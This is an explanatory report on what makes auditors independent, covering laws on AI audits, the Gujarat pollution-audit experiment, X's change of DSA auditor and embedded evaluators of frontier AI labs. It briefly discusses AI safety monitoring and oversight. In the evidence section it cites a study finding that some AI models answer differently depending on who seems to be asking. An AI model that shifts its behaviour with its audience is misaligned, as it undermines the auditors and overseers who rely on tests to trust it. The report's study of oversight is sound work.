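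The ban on past involvement has no time limit, so it is stricter than the 12-month rule for platforms. But it covers only the tool under audit, so a consultant could help a vendor build one product and then audit another. The definition would probably have excluded the team in the pymetrics dispute, because several of the study's co-authors worked for the vendor, but it would not have excluded outsiders whom pymetrics paid.

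The city doesn't require auditors to have any qualifications, and it doesn't license them, inspect their work or give them a right to data. In practice, auditors get only the data the vendor or employer agrees to provide, and nobody checks whether they know enough to notice that something is missing.

### Developers of frontier AI models

Illinois is the first US state to require developers of frontier AI models to hire an outside auditor. The governor signed the act on 6 July 2026, despite the Trump administration's strong opposition to state laws on AI developers (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*). The act takes effect on 1 January 2027. The audits start a year later and apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

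The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* forbids a developer from hiring an auditor if either has a financial interest in the other. This rules out either one owning shares in the other. The act doesn't define "financial interest", but it allows the developer to pay for the audit, so an ordinary audit fee can't count as one. A court could decide either way on a consulting contract worth ten times the audit fee.

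The act also does not limit how many years a firm can serve. It relies more on disclosure. The audit report must list the people who did the work, describe how the firm manages conflicts of interest and name any conflicts those people have. The lead auditor must sign it. These rules would let readers spot a compromised auditor unless the developer redacts the relevant passage, but only after the audit is over.

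The developer must give the auditor all the materials she reasonably needs, including unredacted versions of documents it has published. It may also require her to read them on its premises and may restrict the notes she takes. Some of these restrictions make sense for documents that could help someone steal a model, but they would also make it harder for a second auditor to check the first one's conclusions.

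The state can fine a developer up to $1 million for failing to have the required audit, and up to $3 million for later violations. The act has no separate penalty for an auditor who does poor work. Much of the audit concerns whether the developer followed its own safety framework, so a vague framework makes the audit easier to pass. The platform rules have the same weakness.

California and New York have similar laws on frontier AI, and neither requires an independent audit, according to the law firm Cooley. Both require large developers to describe how they use third parties to assess catastrophic risks. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* calls this "a self-described policy commitment". Neither law sets a minimum standard for who the third parties are.

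#### A federal bill with licensed auditors

Congress is considering stronger rules. In June 2026 a bipartisan group of House members released a draft of the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. Cybersecurity Dive reports that under the draft, a federal centre for AI standards would have certified "independent verification organizations" (IVOs) to audit AI companies. A narrower bill, the FRONTIER Act, followed in July. The Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House* describes it as the legislative text for one part of the draft.

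The FRONTIER Act is still a proposal. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that the bill had five original cosponsors, who want uniform national standards instead of differing state laws. If it does not pass before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its supporters will have to reintroduce it.

The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill in the U.S. House of Representatives, would set two levels of audit requirements. Large developers would hire an auditor each year, under a ban on financial interests almost identical to the one in Illinois. A very large developer, with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years, would also need an assessment by an IVO. The Commerce Department would license an IVO after finding that it had shown its independence "from the artificial intelligence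 industry", which is a broader standard than independence from one client. Read strictly, this standard might exclude firms that get most of their income from auditing AI companies, as specialist auditors presumably would. The bill leaves the details to later regulations.

Its most unusual provision would require the department to revoke an IVO's licence if a model the IVO had verified turned out to be inadequately protected against catastrophic risk. The IVO could keep its licence by showing that it had reported the problem and recommended an adequate repair, and that the developer had failed to carry it out. None of the seven sets of rules in the tables links an auditor's right to work so directly to whether the auditor caught the failure. The provision could also make auditors defensive, because an IVO that recommends many repairs, most of them unnecessary, is more likely to have included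 the one that mattered.

#### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the president's preferred term for AI. Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). It creates no legal duties (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*), although it mentions that the measures may one day belong in law.

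The accord calls for four layers of control at each company: internal controls on its models, an internal team to check those controls, an outside check, and oversight by the board. For the outside check, the company must "partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator", according to the Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The auditor then assesses whether the company's controls, monitoring and detection are "operating as intended".

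The accord doesn't define "independent". Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that two companies could therefore meet the same commitment with audits of very different rigour. She runs a firm that sells accredited AI audits and would benefit from stricter rules, but readers can confirm her point by reading the clause. The accord is clear on only one item in the tables above, which is that the company appoints the auditor.

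The criterion is also weak. Suppose a company intends its monitoring system to examine 1% of conversations for signs of weapons research. If the system does so, an auditor can truthfully report that it is operating as intended without asking whether 1% is enough. The companies have also agreed to meet regularly to set standards, and could use those meetings to fix both problems.

### High-risk systems under the EU AI Act

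The EU AI Act of 2024 sets rules for high-risk AI systems and requires a check before sale that each system meets them. For most of the decisions in this report, the provider does this check itself. The provider is the company or public body that develops the system or has it developed under its own name.

The act lists eight areas of high-risk use. Providers assess their own systems, with no outside auditor required, in seven of them: critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services (including public benefits and credit scoring), law enforcement, migration, and justice and democratic processes. For example, a company that sells software for rejecting job applicants or calculating a claimant's benefits reviews its own quality system and technical documents, signs a declaration and applies the CE mark.

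The eighth area is biometrics, such as face recognition. A provider can choose self-assessment if it has fully applied the relevant European standards. If those standards don't exist or the provider has applied only part of them, it must go to a notified body. For systems that police, immigration or asylum authorities will use, a public market surveillance authority takes the notified body's place. AI inside products that already need an outside check, such as many medical devices, follows the existing procedure for those products.

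A notified body must be independent of the provider, the provider's competitors and anyone else with an economic interest in the system. Its managers and assessors may not take a direct part in designing, marketing or using high-risk AI systems, and it may not sell consultancy that conflicts with its assessments. It needs enough qualified staff of its own to judge work that it subcontracts. A national authority designates each notified body, monitors it and can withdraw its status. In biometric cases, the notified body can examine training and test data. It can also examine the trained model if it makes a reasoned request and other methods have failed.

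These rules are about as strict as those for company auditors, and stricter in some respects, but they apply to a small share of systems. The EU allowed self-assessment for other systems partly because outside certifiers had limited experience with AI. A certificate from an incompetent certifier could be worse than none if buyers trusted it. But under self-assessment, the person who decides whether a benefits system is ready may be a close colleague of someone whose bonus depends on selling it.

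The EU AI Act's rules for notified bodies have applied since 2 August 2025. The act originally set the main duties to start on 2 August 2026 for the eight listed areas and on 2 August 2027 for AI in regulated products. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. Older guides still give the original timetable, so the current consolidated text is a safer source for anyone planning an assessment.

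### Certificates for AI management systems

An organisation can also ask a private firm to certify its AI management system, meaning its policies and processes for AI. The firm assesses the system against ISO/IEC 42001, and ISO/IEC 42006:2025 sets out what the firm itself must be able to do. ISO/IEC 42006 adds requirements on knowledge of AI and on the time an audit should take to ISO/IEC 17021-1, the general standard for certifiers of management systems.

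Under the general standard, a certifier may not sell management system consultancy, even to organisations it doesn't certify. It also may not carry out internal audits for the clients it certifies. If it has carried out internal audits for an organisation, the standard recommends waiting at least two years before certifying that organisation. The same wait applies to auditors who provided consultancy to the client while working elsewhere. Accreditation bodies, such as UKAS in Britain, check certifiers against these standards, partly by watching them at work.

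Certifiers face tighter limits on consultancy than auditors of online platforms do. But an ISO 42001 certificate covers only the management system, so a buyer who sees one advertised should also ask for evidence about the decisions.

### National audit offices

A ministry that hires its own auditor can suppress the report, so most countries have a national audit office that ministers do not control. INTOSAI, the international association of these offices, set out eight principles for them in its 2007 Mexico Declaration. These include legal protection for the head of the office, unrestricted access to information, and freedom to decide what to report and when.

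In Britain, the head of the National Audit Office serves a single ten-year term, with no reappointment to hope for. The prime minister can propose a candidate only with the agreement of the chair of the Commons' public accounts committee, who is by convention an opposition member. Dismissing the head requires a vote of both houses of Parliament. A parliamentary commission, rather than the Treasury, examines the office's budget. In the United States, the head of the Government Accountability Office serves a single 15-year term.

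PwC's review of Robodebt never reached a final report. A national audit office with the protections in the Mexico Declaration would have been better placed to produce one, because it wouldn't have needed the department's permission to finish or publish.

These offices also have limits. The British office may not question the merits of policy objectives. It could report that software departs from the statute, or that a ministry spends €3 to recover each €1 of debt, but it could not object that the statute's aims are cruel. An office under a similar restriction would have found it hard to challenge the all-or-nothing rule in the Dutch benefits affair, at least while the courts upheld the rule. An audit office also chooses its subjects from across the whole government, so a particular algorithm may go unaudited for years.

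### Internal audit and its reporting line

Internal auditors work for the organisation they examine, so they can be independent of the managers whose work they check but not of the organisation itself. Under the Global Internal Audit Standards, which have applied since January 2025, the reporting line is meant to secure this independence. The head of internal audit reports to the board on findings and the plan of work, and usually to the chief executive on everyday matters such as expenses and office space.

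The board should approve the audit plan and budget and decide whether to hire or dismiss the head of internal audit. If the head of the fraud team had any of these powers, he could remove his own team from next year's plan. The standards also presume that an auditor lacks objectivity about any activity she was responsible for in the past 12 months. They require an outside assessment of the whole internal audit function at least every five years.

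An internal auditor's reporting line works only if it leads to someone independent. A founder who controls the board can overrule the auditor whatever the formal reporting line. Government departments often have no board with real power over the minister, and some use an audit committee with outside members instead.

The White House accord adopts part of this model. Its fourth layer is an independent committee of directors that receives reports from internal and external auditors. In the second layer, an internal team checks that the controls work and that "any issues are remediated", but it is less clear who makes the repairs. If the team makes them, it will be checking its own work the following year. A company can avoid this by having engineers make the repairs and the internal team test them.

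### A checklist, and an auditor who designed the controls

The person appointing an auditor can ask the same questions whatever law applies. Suppose an AI company wants to hire Calder, an imaginary firm with 60 staff, to audit its controls against dangerous uses of its model, starting in December 2028. Calder designed those controls, finishing in March 2028.

| Question | Warning sign | Calder's answer |
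|---|---|---|
| Did the firm or anyone on the team design, build or run what they will examine? | Yes, and it is still in use | Yes, nine months ago |
| Does either side own part of the other? | Any shares, options or loans | No |
| What other services has the firm sold the auditee, or does it hope to sell? | They are worth more than the audit | $2 million of design work; the audit fee is $400,000 |
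| Could the fee depend on the result? | A bonus for a clean report or for certification | No, the fee is fixed |
| How long has the firm audited this client? | Over ten years, or five under the same lead auditor | This is the first year |
| Does the team understand the system and the law? | It has to ask the auditee what to test | Yes, better than any rival |
| Does the contract guarantee access and the right to report unfavourable findings? | The auditee can withhold data or edit the report | Yes |
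| Who chose the auditor, and who can dismiss it? | A manager whose work is under audit | The head of safety, who commissioned the controls |
| Who will check the auditor's work? | Nobody outside the firm | Nobody |

Calder does well on five of the nine questions. It has no shares in the company, its fee is fixed and its staff are excellent. But when a control fails a test, Calder's staff will have to decide whether to report that Calder sold the client a faulty control for $2 million.

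Each set of rules covers a different kind of client, but the same dates can be applied to all of them. If the client were an online platform, Calder could not start the audit before March 2029, because the European Commission counts the design of internal controls as a related service. Even then, Calder would be examining its own work if the controls were still in use. As a certifier or notified body, it could not combine this kind of consultancy with its assessments at all. If the controls were part of a hiring tool in New York City, Calder's role in developing the tool would permanently disqualify it.

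It is unclear whether Calder would count as independent under the Illinois act. Calder has no obvious financial interest in the company, its fee does not depend on the result, and the act has no rule on earlier services. Calder would have to disclose the conflict in its report. The attorney general could still argue that this was not an "independent audit", and a cautious company would not want to be the test case. Under the White House accord, the company could simply call Calder independent.

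The company's best argument for hiring Calder as its auditor is that a new firm might need months to learn what Calder already knows. The company can keep most of that advantage if its board committee hires another firm, gives it Calder's design documents and pays Calder to answer its questions. The new firm should choose its own tests, because Calder is likely to suggest the ones it thought of when it designed the controls.

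## Who chooses and pays the auditor, and how that changes findings

In most audits, the organisation being audited chooses and pays the auditor, and decides whether to hire them again. The law often forbids fees that depend on the result, but auditors may still consider their chances of being rehired. Researchers have studied how this arrangement affects findings in pollution audits, vehicle tests and factory inspections, where they had more data than is so far available on audits of algorithms.

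### How findings bend without fraud

Suppose an audit firm earns €50,000 a year in profit from a client and expects to keep it for another five years. If a harsh report raises the chance of losing the client by 30 percentage points, the report costs the firm an average of 0.3 × €250,000 = €75,000, more than a year's profit from the client. The auditor can avoid this cost without falsifying anything, by accepting an explanation she would otherwise have checked or by moving a finding from the summary to an appendix.

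Clients can also shop for a lenient auditor, and this works even if no auditor cares about money. Suppose that, of ten honest firms, seven would always report a borderline practice and three never would. A client that picks a firm at random has a 30% chance of a clean report. If it replaces any firm that reports the practice with one it hasn't tried, the chance of a clean report rises to 53% in the second year and 71% in the third.

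The effect of familiarity is harder to see. After eight years with the same client, an auditor knows the staff and tends to believe them. She may also have approved a faulty practice seven times, so reporting it now would mean admitting that she had missed it.

*Why Good Accountants Do Bad Audits* (Bazerman, Loewenstein and Moore, 2002) argues that unconscious bias explains more bad audits than corruption does. People find evidence more convincing when it supports a conclusion that benefits them, even when they believe they are being fair. In one experiment, 139 professional auditors judged five ambiguous accounting cases. Half imagined that the company whose accounts they were reading had hired them, and the other half imagined working for a different company that did business with it. The first group was about 30% more likely to decide that the accounts followed the rules. A real client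 might have more influence than an imaginary one, but real auditors also have to worry about lawsuits and their reputations.

If Bazerman and colleagues are right, threatening to punish dishonesty won't help much, because biased auditors don't think they are dishonest. Their argument also implies that the bias is worst where the criterion is vague. An auditor can persuade herself that a company's precautions were "reasonable" much more easily than that a missing date is there.

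### The Gujarat experiment

The best evidence on changing these incentives comes from a two-year experiment in Gujarat, an industrial state in western India. Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues ran it with the state's pollution regulator and describe it in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013).

Since 1996, Gujarat's most polluting plants have had to hire an auditor every year. The auditor visits three times, measures pollutants in the wastewater and chimney gases, and sends a report to the plant and the regulator. Regulators, auditors and plants all told researchers that the reports were unreliable, even though a firm could audit the same plant for at most three years in a row and the regulator could decertify an auditor who filed a false report. Plants reported paying an average of 24,000 rupees (about $480) for an audit, while a proper audit of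 a textile plant, the most common type in the study, cost around 40,000. At those prices, many auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

The experiment covered 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. The researchers chose 233 of them at random for a new system and left the other 240 under the old one. The new system had four parts:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant could not choose another.
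- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the measurements and a small profit.
- Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. They measured the same pollutants at the same spot and gave no warning.
- In the second year, the auditor's pay depended on how closely her readings matched the repeats. The most accurate half of auditors received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

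Near the end of the second year, the engineers also made surprise visits to a sample of plants under the old system. The auditors there didn't know about these visits, and the results didn't affect their pay. In 29% of cases, the auditor had reported a reading within the legal limit when the true reading was above it. Many of the false readings were just under the limit, perhaps because a plant that barely complies attracts less attention than one that reports very low pollution.

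Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by 23 percentage points, or 80%, to about 6%. Some firms worked under both systems at once (9 of 42 in the first year and 15 of 34 in the second), and the same firm reported more truthfully at the plants assigned to it than at the plants that had hired it. These firms evidently knew how to measure pollution, so better auditors did not cause the change.

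Plants under both systems knew when the auditor was coming and could run their filters harder that day, which may explain some of the gap between audit and surprise-visit results. But it can't easily explain why the gap was so much smaller under the new system, where plants had more reason to clean up for the auditor.

Plants also polluted less under the new system. Surveyors measured pollution at plants in both groups about six months after the last audits, and the average was 0.21 standard deviations lower in the new system's group (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The dirtiest plants had cut the most. They had the most to fear from an accurate report because the regulator kept its harshest penalties, such as disconnecting the electricity, for plants far above the limit. Better audits might not have reduced pollution if the regulator had never punished anyone.

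The researchers tested the four parts as a package, so how much each one contributed is unknown. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. If plants choose their own auditors, a reputation for leniency still wins business, even with some repeat measurements. If nobody repeats the measurements, a well-paid auditor can still make up the numbers. Random assignment also fails if the fee doesn't cover the work. They have some evidence that paying auditors for accuracy helped in the second year, but it is weaker because they did not randomise that part separately.

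The higher fee alone is unlikely to explain the result. The new system paid 21,000 rupees more than the old one, but an auditor who had been skipping the measurements would have had to spend about 26,000 rupees more to do the job properly. If nobody had been checking, she could on average have earned more by continuing to skip them.

Copying the design for decisions about people raises two problems. First, a second team can measure pollution again a few days later, but two competent lawyers may disagree about whether an appeals process is fair. Second, the researchers raised the money for the central fund themselves, so the experiment does not show who would pay for such a system permanently.

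### Competition, repeat visits and rotation

Vehicle testing in New York State suggests that more competition among auditors can make audits worse when the customer wants a pass, contrary to what regulators often hope. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) analysed 28 million emissions tests from more than 11,000 garages. Garages with more competitors nearby passed considerably more cars, and they were more likely to lose the customers they failed. Because the state limited what garages could charge, they could not simply cut prices to win business, but they could be lenient, which benefits the owners of polluting cars and harms everyone who breathes the exhaust.

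Clothing brands and other buyers commission audits of their suppliers' factories to look for violations such as child labour and locked fire exits. In *Monitoring Global Supply Chains*, Short, Toffel and Hugill (2016) studied nearly 17,000 of these audits. Auditors reported fewer violations when the factory paid for the audit than when the buyer did, and fewer when one of the auditors had been to that factory before. They reported more when the team had more experience and training.

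Neither study was an experiment, so other differences may explain the results. Factories that pay for their own audits may be better run, for example. Research on credit ratings partly avoids this problem. Strobl and Xia, cited by Duflo and colleagues, compared two agencies that rated the same companies, one paid by the companies and the other by investors. The gap between their ratings was wider where the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake. Differences in how well the companies were run can't easily explain that, since both agencies rated the same ones.

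The evidence on compulsory rotation is mixed. Lennox, Wu and Zhang (2014), in *Does Mandatory Rotation of Audit Partners Improve Audit Quality?*, found that auditors of Chinese companies corrected the accounts more often in a partner's last year before rotation and in the successor's first year. A partner who knows that a colleague will soon read her files has a reason to be careful. But Italy has long required companies to change the whole audit firm, and Cameran, Francis and colleagues (2015), in *Are There Adverse Consequences of Mandatory Auditor Rotation?*, found that the quality of audited earnings there was lower in a new firm's first three years than later. Replacing only the partner keeps the firm's knowledge of the client, which may explain the difference. Gujarat's three-year limit did not prevent false reports, and a firm that has to leave one plant still needs other plants to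 hire it.

### X changes its auditor

X, formerly Twitter, recently replaced an auditor that had criticized it. The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess and reduce "systemic risks", such as risks to public health or civic debate. According to Albert's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?*, EY, Deloitte and KPMG carried out 17 of the first 19 audits under the act. The three firms mostly checked whether a platform had a documented process, and mostly gave positive conclusions.

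X had hired a different firm, FTI Consulting, which was the only auditor to give negative conclusions on these duties. FTI found that X had not properly assessed how its recommendation algorithms, content moderation and advertising affected the risks. X told FTI that it had separately assessed the risks from its use of data, but did not produce that assessment. Under X's "Freedom of Speech, Not Reach" policy, more borderline posts stay up but fewer people see them. FTI criticised X for counting this policy only as a way to reduce risk, although leaving such posts up can also create risk.

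X declined to carry out FTI's recommendations on systemic risk. It argued that the European Commission was still investigating the same duties, that their meaning was uncertain, and that the Commission might disagree with FTI. For the next audit, X hired BDO. Of the 19 platforms and search engines, only X and AliExpress changed auditors that year.

BDO's *X's Digital Services Act (DSA) Report* covers August 2024 to June 2025. BDO counted 75 obligations and reached a positive conclusion, with or without comments, on 51 of them. For another 14, nothing had happened during the period for BDO to test, so it looked only at how X had designed its processes. BDO reached no conclusion on the remaining ten, which included the main duties on systemic risk, because the Commission had opened formal proceedings.

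BDO labelled its overall opinion "negative" only because of those ten gaps, and wrote that it would otherwise have been "positive with comments". A reader who compares only the labels may therefore think that two auditors in a row found serious faults at X, but the second did not test the duties where the first had found serious faults.

X was free to change auditors, and its motive isn't public. But BDO belongs to an industry group that had already advised its members not to reach conclusions in this situation, so X could predict that BDO wouldn't reach any. Whatever X's motive, the public learned nothing new about the duties that mattered most.

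### Why auditors decline to conclude

The European Contact Group, whose members include EY, Deloitte and KPMG, advises auditors to issue a disclaimer of opinion in many cases where the Commission is already investigating the duty being audited. A disclaimer states that the auditor reaches no conclusion. Auditors had issued such disclaimers for AliExpress, Facebook, Instagram and TikTok before BDO audited X.

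The reason given is that the Commission may have important evidence that the auditor hasn't seen. BDO similarly argued in its report that it could not design suitable tests because it had not received enough documents explaining the Commission's reasons or the benchmarks behind the proceedings. Albert suspects that auditors also worry about being sued if they approve a platform's conduct and the Commission later fines the platform for it.

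The point about benchmarks has some force, because nobody has settled how much a platform must do to reduce a risk to civic debate, and the Commission's file might contain the closest thing to an answer. The point about unseen evidence is weaker, because auditors never see everything and can say what their conclusion rests on. FTI reached conclusions on X even though the Commission had opened proceedings against the platform in December 2023.

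An auditor could also test and report the facts, and disclaim an opinion only on whether the platform broke the law. For example, she could check whether a platform can produce its own risk assessment, and no document in the Commission's file would change the answer. If she does no tests, a platform gets less scrutiny from its auditor as soon as the Commission suspects it of something, possibly for years if the case goes to appeal. Daniel Holznagel, whom Albert cites, doubts that these disclaimers have a legal basis. As of December 2025, the Commission had not formally addressed the question.

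### Remedies and what they cost

The main remedies each deal with a different source of pressure, so their costs are easier to judge side by side.

| Remedy | What it removes | What it costs or leaves in place |
|---|---|---|
| A regulator assigns the auditor | Shopping, and the hope of pleasing the client to keep the job | The regulator needs staff and a supply of competent firms; a bad match is hard to undo |
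| Flat fees from a common pool | Dependence on one client, and price cutting | Someone has to set the levy and the fee; lazy auditors earn as much as careful ones unless someone checks |
| Public auditors | The auditee's power over the auditor's income | Salaries, recruitment, and political pressure when the auditee is a ministry |
| A ban on owning shares in the auditee | A direct stake in the auditee's success | Very cheap, but leaves the fee and the friendships |
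| A body that inspects auditors | The expectation that nobody will notice a poor audit | Inspectors and access to the files; problems may surface only after people have relied on the report |

A ban on auditors owning shares in the companies they audit is worth having because it costs little, but it would not have affected the large fees Enron paid Arthur Andersen. In Gujarat, a fee high enough to cover real measurements was about $420 more per plant per year than the going rate, plus the cost of repeat visits. That seems modest next to the harm from industrial pollution. The equivalent for a hospital algorithm or a benefits system would cost far more because the audit takes much longer.

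Some evidence also suggests that inspecting auditors helps. *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (Lamoreaux, 2016) compared foreign auditors whose governments let the US audit regulator inspect them with foreign auditors whose governments did not. Both groups audited US-listed companies. Auditors open to inspection were more likely to warn that a client might go out of business and to report serious weaknesses in its controls.

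Random assignment needs enough auditors to choose from. Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment. If a field has only three competent firms and all of them have worked for the auditee, a regulator gains little by choosing among them at random. When the auditee is part of the government, the body that assigns the auditor should not answer to the same minister as the auditee.

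Someone commissioning a single audit can't set up a national pool, but she can borrow parts of the idea. She can offer a non-renewable five-year contract, give a committee outside the audited department the power to end it early, and promise to publish the reasons for any early termination. US-listed companies already have to publicly report a change of auditor, along with any recent disagreements with the old one. The audit firm might still hope for other work from the same client, so the contract should exclude that too.

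### Does distance cost expertise?

Most of these remedies make the auditor more independent of the auditee. The usual objection is that an outsider who visits for three weeks won't understand a complicated system well enough to find its worst faults. In 2026 this became a practical question for the companies that build the most capable AI models.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, proposed that each of these companies give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access". Amodei runs Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and he committed the company to doing this whether or not others followed. The evaluators would check whether a company keeps its safety commitments, report incidents, and examine its finished models and how it trains them. He cited bank supervisors who work alongside a bank's employees as a precedent.

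Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outside evaluators need to work closely with the company they evaluate. Outside evaluators have often tested only the final version of a model, shortly before its release. But a model can cause harm months earlier, while only the company's staff are using it. The danger also depends on things that testing the model won't reveal, such as whether the company monitors it everywhere it runs. Apollo has been working towards becoming an embedded evaluator, so it has an interest in the conclusion, but an evaluator who sees only the final model plainly can't observe what happened before it existed.

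#### The risk of capture

Critics fear that embedded evaluators will come to see things as the company does. In Krywko's *Can independent AI auditors keep up with frontier AI development?*, Maurice Chiodo, a mathematician who says he has audited around 30 AI companies, describes how auditors get a badge and a desk, go for drinks with the staff on Fridays and then find it hard to criticise people who are almost their friends. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law, calls the arrangement "an absolute recipe for cultural capture". Yet Chiodo also thinks that auditors mainly need access to people, because a million documents are no more use than none if nobody explains them. Such access is hard to give without some of the friendliness he worries about.

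Bank supervisors work for the state, so the banks they supervise can't choose or dismiss them. Even so, they can be too deferential. After the 2008 financial crisis, the Federal Reserve Bank of New York commissioned a review of its own work. David Beim's *Report on Systemic Risk and Bank Supervision* (2009) found that its supervisors had deferred too much to the banks. Evaluators chosen by the company they evaluate have less protection than those supervisors had.

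On 18 September 2026 Anthropic named the consultancy Accenture as an embedded evaluator. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic will pay for the work directly and that Accenture is already the largest user of its coding tool, Claude Code. That makes this a second-party audit, even if both companies call it independent. Accenture has good reason to want the product to be safe, but also a reason not to publish findings that would alarm its own clients. Anthropic said pooled or government funding would be better but that neither existed yet. Its *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) also acknowledges there are no standards for what embedded evaluators should see or how they should report it.

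The arrangement with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, involves fewer financial ties. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that a METR team had begun receiving employee-like access, and specified that evaluators shouldn't own equity in the company. METR's only compensation for its first big assessment was free use of Anthropic's models, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

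Whether this makes METR independent is disputed. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, objects that many AI evaluators share board members, former staff and funders with each other and with the industry, and that much of the money comes from charities in the effective altruism movement. These ties matter for independence in appearance, but they don't show which way the findings would lean. A donor who fears that AI will cause a catastrophe might prefer an alarming report to a reassuring one, which would also be a bias.

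#### What Anthropic redacted

Anthropic kept the right to remove proprietary, legally privileged or security-sensitive information from evaluators' reports. Amodei promised that the company could not remove a finding just because it was unfavourable. Chiodo thinks that reserving any such right means "you've already lost the game", and Edwards expects commercial and political motives to decide what gets cut.

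METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which came out on 5 November, estimated how much faster Anthropic was improving its models, based on about eleven weeks of work inside the company. METR could publish its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the material could help other AI developers catch up. That may well be true, but readers can't check it, or check whether the evidence supports METR's conclusions.

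However, METR had negotiated the right to say that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them, and it published a table of the important evidence that it could and couldn't discuss. It also disagreed with Anthropic in public. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models Anthropic had in July was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed the company's own early warning threshold. A captured evaluator would probably have left that out. But eleven weeks is a short time in which to be captured, so reports from the third or fourth year will be better evidence.

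Redaction would do less damage if someone outside the company could read the full version. A regulator, or a second evaluator bound by the same confidentiality rules, could check whether the redacted evidence supports the conclusions and whether the reasons for removing it were genuine.

#### Keeping the expertise

All of these arrangements are voluntary, so each company sets its own terms. OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the agreements fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive pledged in September. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes writing auditing and embedded evaluators into law. A law could also settle who pays. Access alone may achieve little, however. *Principles for Embedded Evaluations*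 (Apollo Research, 2026) warns that evaluators also need enough resources and that their findings must influence the company's decisions.

In the factory audits, experienced, well-trained teams reported more violations, while auditors who had already visited the same factory reported fewer. Rotating experienced auditors among similar companies could therefore preserve their expertise while reducing the familiarity that seems to weaken audits. For example, an evaluator could spend one year inside Anthropic and the next inside OpenAI, paid from a pool funded by all the developers. She would arrive knowing how such companies work but without friends on the staff. The developers would probably object that she also knows a competitor's secrets, so she would need strict confidentiality rules and perhaps a gap of several months between postings, during which the pool would have to keep paying her.

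## Getting the access and evidence an audit needs

Even an auditor with no ties to the benefits office depends on it for most of what she sees. If the office gives her only the manual and an hour with the manager, she can report only on those. To find the doubled incomes, she needs payslips or a copy of the software to run. The right to both should be written into her contract before she starts, because the office will be less willing to agree once she has found something.

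### What each kind of evidence can show

| Evidence | A serious failure it would reveal | A serious failure it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Policies and records | The manual contains a rule with no basis in the statute | The manual is right but the software departs from it |
| Interviews | Caseworkers sign whatever the software shows because they must clear thirty files a day | The software doubles some incomes and nobody on the staff has noticed |
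| Behavioural tests | The software doubles the income of a made-up claimant with two payslips in one month | Caseworkers override correct results for claimants with foreign names |
| Logs of real decisions | The same overrides, if the log holds the result before and after | People who cannot read the form give up and never enter the log |
| Outcomes for the people affected | Families lose their homes over debts they did not owe | An emergency valve at a chemical plant is broken, but there has been no emergency yet |
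| Model internals and training data | A model that hospitals use to find sick patients learned to predict cost | Nurses ignore the model's score for some patients |

Documents are usually the easiest evidence to get, and occasionally one document is enough to answer the audit's question, as the 2014 legal advice on Robodebt might have been. But a manual describes only what is supposed to happen. Interviews can show where practice differs from the manual, provided that the auditor chooses whom to interview and the manager is not present. A clerk may know that the January results always look odd without knowing why, and the auditor can then investigate those results.

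A behavioural test covers only the inputs the auditor thinks of. If all her made-up claimants are paid monthly, the test will miss errors that affect only people paid at other intervals. Zhong, Raghunathan and colleagues found in *User awareness in frontier models* that some AI models answer slightly differently depending on who seems to be asking. Auditors therefore also need records of ordinary use to support their test results. But those records can't replace tests. Jacob Steinhardt, who worked on that study, told Krywko that sampling real conversations doesn't help anyone anticipate new problems.

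Logs and samples can also leave out the cases that matter. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) describes this problem for online platforms. A sample of the posts now online shows what users see after moderation, but it contains none of the posts that moderators deleted. An auditor who wants to know how many lawful posts the platform removed needs a sample of everything users uploaded.

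Outcomes are the most direct evidence of what people care about, but they appear late and can have several causes. A family that receives an unlawful debt demand may lose its home because of the demand or because a parent lost a job the same month. To separate these causes, the auditor has to trace individual cases or compare the families with similar ones that received no demand.

A model's internals include its weights, the numbers it has learned from data, but auditors can rarely find a fault by reading them directly. Training records can make a fault much easier to see. The developers of the hospital program trained it to predict cost, so anyone who checked this could have asked whether cost was a good measure of illness.

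### How auditors checked four platforms

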